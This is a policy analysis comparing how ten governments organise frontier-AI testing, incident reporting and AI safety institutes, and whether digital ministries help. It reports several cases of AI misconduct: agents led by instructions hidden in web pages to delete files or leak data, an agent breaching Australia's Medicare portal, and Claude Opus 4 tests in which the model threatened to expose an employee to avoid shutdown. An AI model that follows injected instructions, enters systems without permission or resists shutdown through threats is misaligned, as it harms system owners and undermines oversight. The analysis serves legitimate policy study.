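The June minutes, 數位發展部's *第25次主管會議紀錄* (2026), describe a test by the National Institute of Cyber Security of two tools for running AI agents, OpenClaw and NemoClaw. The institute found that malicious add-ons or instructions hidden in a web page could lead an agent to delete files or leak data. NemoClaw's isolation feature blocked some of the attacks, but neither tool could reliably keep an agent from losing its safety rules over a long run.

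This is the closest Taiwan has come to a published test related to loss of control. It covered the software around a model, not the model's capabilities. Still, the institute warned about badly contained agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and advised users to isolate them, have people review their actions and keep backups. Its staff can evidently test agents, and the institute already does some of AIEC's practical work.

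### Taiwan's bug hunt and the visit to Washington

MODA's most practical step was the bug hunt. Software companies could enter their products from July 1, and the hunt focused on high-risk core software in government offices and important security tools. Outside hackers look for flaws, and MODA encouraged them to use AI. The National Institute of Cyber Security reviews the findings as a neutral party and helps the companies fix their products early.

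This was the second such hunt, so MODA did not invent it in response to Mythos. It still suits the threat well, because flaws that friendly hackers find in July can be fixed before attackers use AI models to exploit them. But the hackers would be limited to the AI tools they could get. If Mythos was much better than those tools, they would miss the kinds of flaws that the Japanese government could find with it in its own systems.

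Minister Lin Yi-jing had a chance to ask for better access when he led a delegation to Washington in September. The delegation met American officials, four think tanks, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, according to Newtalk's *林宜敬率團訪美華府 從AI到資安深化台美數位韌性合作* (2026). It discussed with OpenAI using advanced AI to analyze threats, find vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. MODA said Taiwan faces about 2.6 million cyberattacks a day and that hackers had begun to use AI to work more efficiently. The ministry hoped to deepen exchanges on advanced models and explore using them to protect government and critical infrastructure. That wording suggests Taiwan still had no arrangement like Japan's more than three months after Katayama's announcement.

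Lin also used the trip to present Taiwan's model evaluations as a check on how well AI understands the island's language, history and society, and quoted George Orwell on controlling the past. When two members of the US Congress visited in June, he had proposed that American AI companies use Taiwan's Chinese texts to develop models with a democratic outlook, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Deputy minister Hou Yi-hsiu, asked to speak on AI for good in New York on September 29, presented the AI Basic Act and the risk framework as Taiwan's way of keeping AI safe, the ministry said. The act and the framework are achievements, but neither would have stopped an agent from breaking into a Taiwanese system.

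Taiwan also had less diplomatic access than Japan. Most governments do not recognize it, and Hou pointed out that its exclusion from the United Nations keeps it out of AI safety work there. Japan's finance minister could settle the matter with a US counterpart over three weeks. MODA's officials have fewer such channels, so the slower result is only weak evidence against the ministry. The issues MODA chose to raise are a better basis for judging it, and it spent much of its time abroad on how models describe Taiwan.

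### South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom

South Korea's safety institute held its workshop with J-AISI in October, six months after the Mythos announcement and too late to serve as an emergency response. The science ministry had stronger powers under the AI Basic Act, but it had promised to investigate only exceptional cases in the first year, which would probably have kept it from investigating a break-in that hurt nobody.

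Singapore published its most relevant measure, a voluntary framework for AI agents, in January 2026, before the incidents. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to make a person accountable for its actions. Those are the right precautions against the kind of failure that followed in the summer. But they are aimed at companies that deploy agents in Singapore, so they could not have restrained a developer's test in California.

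The British response began in April, when AISI tested Mythos Preview, and involved the prime minister by the end of the year. On November 30, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

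The speech put loss of control, a risk most digital ministries hardly mention, on the agenda of heads of government. Its weakness is timing, because Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Britain could introduce its own incident-reporting requirement for developers without waiting for the rest of the G20.

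### Australia's three months without news

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

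A digital ministry might have found out sooner if it had run the portal and watched it closely. Japan's Digital Agency offers a comparison, though nothing in its account links the attack to AI. On June 25 the agency detected someone opening large numbers of files on a network it runs for other ministries. On July 9 it established that an intruder had entered through a flaw in a piece of network equipment, and it then cut off the connection. The agency disclosed the case on September 11 and said that about 246,000 records on officials and contractors might have leaked.

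This case shows that a digital ministry can detect an intruder by itself. The first sign was an unusual number of opened files, so an agent that looks at a few records and leaves might not trigger an alarm. The case also shows that a digital ministry isn't necessarily more open. The agency told the public 78 days after it detected the problem. It spent some of that time working out what had leaked, but Australians waited roughly as long.

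Taiwan would have had another advantage if an official had noticed the breach. Its rules have long required public bodies to report incidents within one hour of discovery, through a system with MODA's cybersecurity administration at the top. In Australia, the delay seems to have come before anyone in government knew about the breach, so a deadline that runs from discovery probably wouldn't have shortened it.

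The United Kingdom had the best chance of hearing directly from OpenAI, because AISI's testers talk to the company regularly. It also learned of the Claude Mythos 5 incident firsthand, because AISI was running the test. The UK has this access because it has a testing institute. No British law would have required OpenAI to contact the government.

### Who has to report, and to whom

All five main states require some victims of cyberattacks to report them.

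| State | Who must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Public bodies and designated key operators | MODA or the sector's regulator |
| Japan | Operators of key infrastructure | The prime minister's side of government and the sector's ministry |
| South Korea | Providers of online services | The science ministry or its internet security agency |
| Singapore | Owners of critical computer systems | The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, whose agency the digital ministry manages |
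| United Kingdom | Operators of essential services | The sector's regulator |

In Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, these reports go to the digital or science ministry, or to an agency close to it. This is a modest point in favor of such ministries, because officials who see every kind of attack are more likely to notice when several have the same cause. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, a port and a university in one week, three separate regulators might treat the incidents as unrelated.

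But the duty to report falls on the victim, who may have noticed nothing, while the developer of an AI agent may have a record of everything the agent did. If OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare breach in July, a duty on developers to report would have alerted Australia two months earlier. If they found it only in September while going through old records, the duty would also have had to require prompt checks of those records.

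South Korea's AI law comes closest to this because it requires monitoring of safety incidents, but no model met its threshold when the law took effect. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but its definition of these incidents focuses on catastrophic danger, deaths and injuries. A minor breach in Canberra would probably fall outside that definition, and the law doesn't require California to tell Australia.

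A useful rule would simply require a developer to tell the system's owner and the cybersecurity authority of the country concerned within a few days of learning that its agent has entered someone else's system without permission. Taiwan could apply such a rule by requiring foreign developers to appoint local representatives, as it does with foreign advertising platforms, and making those representatives send notices as well as receive them.

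## Comparison with states that have a new digital ministry or none

Germany and Canada both created digital or AI portfolios in May 2025, so each country's oversight of advanced models can be compared before and after the change. Germany now has a testing institute, but the chancellor's security council decided to found it, 13 months after the digital ministry opened. Canada had its institute before it had an AI minister. Of the ten states compared here, only the United Kingdom and the United States, which has no digital ministry, appear to have published dangerous-capability tests of unreleased frontier models.

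### Germany before and after its digital ministry

Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation took over work that several older ministries had shared. Until 2026 the Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity authority, did most of the government's work on the risks of advanced AI, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*. The office does not seem to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation of a frontier model.

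The new ministry did not quickly change this. In July 2025 members of the opposition party AfD asked the government about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to prevent its shutdown. The digital ministry replied that the government had no further information about the tests and learned about such models from various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, a summary of published research (Bundestag, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung*, 2025).

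Ministries often answer hostile questions as briefly as they can, but a team that followed frontier models could at least have cited Anthropic's own account of the tests, published two months earlier.

According to the reply, Germany had no national rules for these models and planned none because European Union law covers them and the AI Office in the European Commission supervises them. German ministers therefore had less reason than those in Taiwan or Japan to write their own law.

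In March 2026 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told parliament that the country was deliberately not creating a new AI "super-authority" (Bundesregierung, 2026). He was talking about enforcing the EU's rules on AI products, which is a different job from testing frontier models, but the speech shows that the ministry strongly preferred to use existing agencies.

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) links the wider interest in an institute to a public debate, after Claude Mythos appeared, about whether attackers could use the model against the German financial system. On June 8, the National Security Council decided to create the institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz leads the council, which includes ministers and representatives of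 the security agencies (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

The government announced the institute's launch in Berlin on August 31, twelve weeks after the decision. The digital and interior ministries set it up together, according to Invest in Berlin, a site that promotes the city to businesses. For now it is a "virtual" institution that relies on two existing agencies. The cybersecurity office covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecom and energy networks, covers other aspects of safety.

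The institute has no power over developers, but a law that took effect on July 29 gave the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) new authority over AI systems in sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers. That authority covers particular uses of AI, so the agency could act against a faulty control system in a power plant. The AI Office remains responsible for frontier models, although the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the Commission to use its powers over them when the agency needs help with its own work.

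On October 27 the German government still had no concrete plans for the long-term organization, staff or funding of its AI safety institute, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Pralle and colleagues report that outside proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, which would put its funding at about the level of the British institute's.

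The digital ministry deserves some credit for the quick launch. By early August it could already report exchanges with French and British institutes and with the AI Office. But the ministry had existed for more than a year before the decision and had apparently not tried to build a testing body in that time, so a new model and the chancellor's worry explain the timing better than the ministry's existence does.

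### Canada had its institute first

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with an initial C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The innovation department housed the institute. The Logic reported that the institute's mandate included testing models, but that officials had not decided whether it would seek to test them before release. Much of the work goes through two older bodies: the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds scientists, and the National Research Council.

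Six months later Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of AI and digital innovation. Solomon's office is in the same innovation department, so Canada did not gain a new ministry. Canada is therefore a weaker test of the claim about digital ministries than Germany, but a good test of whether it helps to have one politician in charge of AI.

The institute has gained money under Solomon. The national AI strategy of June 2026 committed C$50 million to expand it. The money is for tracking new risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Earlier, in July 2025, the institute put C$1 million into a British-led alignment research program (Government of Canada, 2025).

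If the new sum also has to last five years, the institute's budget will double to about C$20 million a year, roughly a sixth of what the UK's AISI receives. The institute gets about 2% of the strategy's C$2.3 billion in spending (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). Turning research into commercial products gets C$130 million (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

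Canada's largest payment for AI safety went to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build a new kind of AI model. The government gave it C$150 million in September 2026, and Germany added €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). Every country could benefit if LawZero succeeds, but the funding does not give Canadian or German officials a way to examine other developers' models. Germany promised its share before settling a long-term budget for its own testers.

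Solomon has been most active in diplomacy. He called a meeting of like-minded ministers on September 18 and talked with other governments about setting up an AI safety organization, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In London on October 13, he renewed Canada's partnership with Britain.

Solomon has not gained an AI law. A bill that would have regulated some AI systems died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, suspended parliament. The 2026 strategy promised legislation on online safety, mainly to protect children. Such a law could cover harmful chatbots, but it is unlikely to require frontier developers to hand over their test results.

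| | Germany before May 2025 | Germany in late 2026 | Canada before May 2025 | Canada in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines advanced models | Cybersecurity office | Institute formed from the cybersecurity office and the network regulator | AI Safety Institute | The same institute |
| Staff for this work | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Money for this work | Unknown | No long-term budget | C$50 million over five years | A further C$50 million |
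| National power over frontier developers | None | None | None | None |

Germany and Canada are giving more attention and money to frontier risk than they did in early 2025, but so are countries that did not create a new portfolio. In the same period, Australia founded a safety institute and Japan decided to expand its existing one. The change in Germany and Canada may therefore have come from progress in AI rather than from the new portfolios.

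### The United States, France and Australia

The American testing body is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness, as Wählisch describes.

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, a small fraction of AISI's budget. The institute nevertheless signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year and tested models from both before their release. In 2025 it found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In 2026 it and AISI examined Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

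The center has little authority of its own, but the White House can back it up. In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models and, for a few weeks, kept new models from British testers. Neither decision required a digital ministry. Both clearly disadvantaged other countries, which is a reason not to copy the American arrangement.

France has a junior minister for AI and digital affairs in its economy ministry but no separate digital ministry. It created its AI institute, INESIA, in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, runs INESIA with the economy ministry's directorate for businesses. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. It coordinates the work of the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE (which also works with Taiwan's AIEC)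 and a government team of data experts.

French specialists took part in the 2025 international exercises on languages and AI agents. INESIA does not appear to have published its own dangerous-capability test of a frontier model, and the number of people working on such tests is unknown.

Australia's institute is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced it in November 2025 and promised A$29.9 million, less than a quarter of what AISI receives in a year. The institute started work in 2026, but OpenAI had no duty to report, so the institute could hardly have revealed the Medicare breach any sooner.

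France and Germany are useful to compare because they have similar economies and the same EU law, and each built its institute from existing agencies. France, which had no digital ministry, set up its institute almost a year and a half earlier. It was also about to host a world summit on AI, which gave President Macron a reason to want something to announce.

### Ten states and five elements of capacity

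In the table, "none known" means that no public example has been found. "Unknown" means that the information is missing, which does not mean zero.

| State | Legal power over frontier developers | Expert staff | Money and computing power | Access before release | Action on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | None | No frontier testers known | NT$100 million for 2027, for product tests | None known | None known |
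| Japan | Can investigate and advise | About 30 in late 2025 | Budget unknown; large public computers | Early use of Mythos for defense | None known |
| South Korea | Can demand risk reports and inspect | About 30 planned for 2025 | Budget unknown; large public computers planned | None known | None known |
| Singapore | None | University team, size unknown | Part of a S$50 million center | None known | None known |
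| United Kingdom | None | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year; priority on public computers | Yes, voluntary | Developers fixed safeguards |
| Germany | Through the EU | From two agencies, number unknown | No long-term budget | Unknown | None known |
| Canada | None | Unknown | C$50 million in 2024 and again in 2026 | Unknown | None known |
| United States | None for testing; has restricted foreign use | Unknown | Up to $10 million in 2024, now unknown | Yes, voluntary | Developers fixed safeguards |
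| France | Through the EU | From four public bodies, number unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Australia | None | Unknown | A$29.9 million | Unknown | None known |

Taiwan has the weakest entries of the five main states. Its legal gap comes from the AI Basic Act. Its staffing gap exists partly because nobody has publicly given the job of testing frontier models to the people at the National Institute of Cyber Security who already have many of the skills.

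MODA also has the money, but has budgeted it for other tests. Access is the hardest part for Taiwan to fix alone, and its ministers' talks with developers in 2024 and 2026 are not known to have led to an agreement. The last column depends on the others because officials need results before they can act on them.

The United Kingdom has strong entries in every column except law. That weakness affects two other columns, because the country could lose part of its access in September 2026 without any developer breaking a rule, and the developers that fixed safeguards after AISI's tests did so voluntarily.

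Wählisch also points out that an institute with this dependence may lose access to a company's next model if it criticizes the company too strongly, while the company can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found. AISI has published some unflattering results despite this pressure, but an outsider can't tell what it has left out.

Few of these ten states have both legal power over frontier AI developers and the skill to test their models. South Korea can demand risk reports but has not published a test of a frontier model. Germany and France can rely on EU law, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so it covers more models. The European Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it, and since August 2, 2026 it can fine the developer. But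 neither Germany nor France is known to have tested a frontier model for severe risks on its own. The two governments that do this testing have no legal right to access the models.

### Does a digital ministry raise capacity?

A simple way to compare these states is to count those that have published a dangerous-capability test of an unreleased frontier model. This measure leaves out secret work, but it is hard to fake because a state needs staff, money and access to the model to run such a test. Canada counts here as a state without a digital ministry because its minister works in an older department.

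| Definition of a digital ministry | States that have one | Of these, published a test | States that have none | Of these, published a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, with the UK, South Korea and Singapore | 6 | 1 (UK) | 4 | 1 (US) |
| Narrow, with those three left out | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 (US) |
| Narrow, with those three counted as having none | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 (UK and US) |

States with a digital ministry do not have a better record than other states under any of these definitions. Moving Canada to the other group would not change this. Under the broad definition, one in seven states with a digital ministry would then have published a test, compared with one in three without. That one state is Britain, which would leave this group if its science department were classed as a research ministry.

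Ten states are far too few for statistical conclusions. If chance alone had decided which two of them published tests, both would have been among the six with a broadly defined digital ministry a third of the time, so even that result would have been weak evidence for the claim. The ten are also not a random sample, because they include the countries with the best-known testing bodies.

The comparison therefore can't measure how much a digital ministry adds or rule out a modest benefit. But it does show that a state can test frontier models without a digital ministry, as the United States does, and that having one doesn't ensure testing, as Taiwan and Japan show.

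### Other explanations

Attention from the head of government is the explanation that best fits these cases. Britain's institute began as a taskforce that reported to the prime minister. Germany's originated in a council led by the chancellor, and Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi called for J-AISI to grow to 200 people. A leader can approve unusual salaries, settle disputes between ministries and call the head of an AI company.

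But a leader's attention is easier to notice when action follows than when it doesn't. Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models in September 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), but Canada's institute remains small. Attention seems to matter most when it comes early and with funding.

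Ties to the developers explain access better than anything else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company's models are at the frontier. Britain's access depends on how useful its testers are to the developers as well as on location.

An early start also helps. The American and British governments announced their institutes in November 2023, before the other eight states had one. Testers who began then have had three years to build tools and get to know the companies. Japan started only three months later, but its institute did not have enough people, and as of spring 2026 it was still planning the environment in which it would evaluate frontier models.

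Strong security agencies make some tests easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised on the design of AISI's hardest cyber ranges, and agencies that already handle secrets can protect an unreleased model. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and Canada and Britain plan to use its channels for sensitive reports on AI. Canada and Australia have had these advantages for decades without becoming leading testers, so they are not enough by themselves.

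National wealth explains the least about why these governments differ. Germany and Japan have larger economies than Britain, and Singapore is richer per resident. Any of the ten governments could afford AISI's £66 million a year, and the American institute first tested unreleased models on a much smaller budget.

These explanations are hard to separate because the United States and Britain have nearly all the advantages: early institutes, capable security agencies and close contact with developers. A state that has only one or two of these advantages and still becomes good at testing would be more informative. Germany could be such a state if its institute gets a budget, since it started late and has no frontier developer.

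### Arguments for putting a digital ministry in charge

One argument for a lead ministry is that somebody has to be responsible. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wants the institute attached to the digital ministry, with the chancellery and the interior and defense ministries involved. It argues in *AI Security Institute* (2026) that a clear lead would keep the strategy coherent, save officials time on coordination and let the institute decide quickly. Bitkom's members would also prefer to deal with a friendly ministry, but the argument holds up regardless of that preference. J-AISI, which has ten parent ministries, has itself complained of slow responses.

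The argument supports putting any one minister in charge, and an interior minister could be just as accountable as a digital minister. A digital minister's main advantage is having fewer other crises to deal with, since an interior minister who has to respond to a terrorist attack will not spend that week on model evaluations.

Another argument concerns hiring. German rules generally stop federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it hard for them to compete with AI companies for staff. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the institute as a federally owned limited company. Germany already has one such company, the innovation agency SPRIND. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and lets it carry over 30% of its yearly federal funding so it can change its plans as technology changes.

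A digital ministry could contribute by drafting a similar law for the institute and arguing for it in cabinet. But parliament would have to pass it, and a research or economy ministry could propose the same text. The company form would not raise pay by itself, because the exemptions have to be in the law.

Supporters also say that foreign institutes need a partner with political weight. Canada is the best example. The agreement that Solomon renewed in London provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and the two governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sending staff to AISI for a few months could help a small institute more than adding several new posts at home.

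However, Canada and Britain first announced this partnership in May 2024, a year before Canada had an AI minister. Solomon expanded a partnership that officials had already arranged. Taiwan has few diplomatic channels, so it might gain more from a digital minister in this respect, but MODA has so far used its foreign contacts mostly for language tests and product standards.

### Arguments against

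The most common objection is that a digital ministry has to promote the industry it would oversee. Two days after the Canadian government announced Solomon's security agreement with Britain, MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) reported that he had announced C$500 million for AI investment. That is ten times the new money for the safety institute. The Bundesnetzagentur also calls itself an "enabler" for the AI companies it supervises, and it will run a program that helps small firms bring AI systems to market faster.

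Governments have separated the promotion of a technology from its regulation before. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and created a separate safety regulator. The case for separation is strongest when the regulator can stop a product, because then its decisions cost the industry money.

This objection also applies to most of the alternatives. The US Commerce Department, the French economy ministry and Australia's industry department all promote business. So does Britain's science department, yet its AISI still publishes alarming results about products from companies the government wants to attract. A duty to promote AI may explain why ministers avoid strict laws, but not why Britain tests frontier models and Taiwan does not.

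A focus on services better explains what happened in Japan and Taiwan. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people have several tasks and their superiors reward the measurable ones, the other tasks suffer. A digital minister can count the officials with access to an AI tool or the models a test center has ranked, but nobody can count the attacks that testers prevented by finding a fault in time. The Digital Agency met its target of 100,000 users for Gennai, while the government's plan for J-AISI included no staffing figure.

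Germany's institute could be drawn toward everyday problems in the same way. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on severe threats from frontier models. According to Wählisch, some researchers want it to cover privacy, employment, health care and law enforcement too. These subjects deserve attention, but they produce far more everyday cases than biological weapons do and could take up all of a small staff's time. Pralle and colleagues add that developers may hesitate to share a model with an institute whose mandate could later expand into regulation.

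The third difficulty is competition with other ministries. Taiwan's legislature took the lead on AI away from MODA and gave it to the research council. In Germany, the digital and interior ministries share the new institute, and the chancellery joined them in choosing its location. A digital ministry is usually the youngest in the cabinet, and it needs the help of older ministries that control the police, the intelligence services and the money. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* reports that Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an earlier proposal for a German institute, warned against simply adding another center to a fragmented field.

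Researchers disagree more sharply about how close testers should be to regulators. Pralle and colleagues worry that, under the arrangement in Berlin, a developer might share confidential results with the institute, and the Bundesnetzagentur might learn of them there and ask the Commission to act against the developer. A developer that foresees this will share less. They therefore suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer.

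Wählisch fears the opposite outcome, in which the testers find a serious threat and nobody has to act on it. General findings would not solve that problem, because a regulator can't order a company to fix a model without knowing which model is dangerous.

Germany could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which findings the institute must report. For example, the rule could cover any model that can take over a well-defended network without help, and leave everything else confidential. Developers would know the terms before they shared a model, and the institute would not have to choose between keeping its access and warning the public. The digital ministry could draft the rule now, while the institute's legal form is still open.
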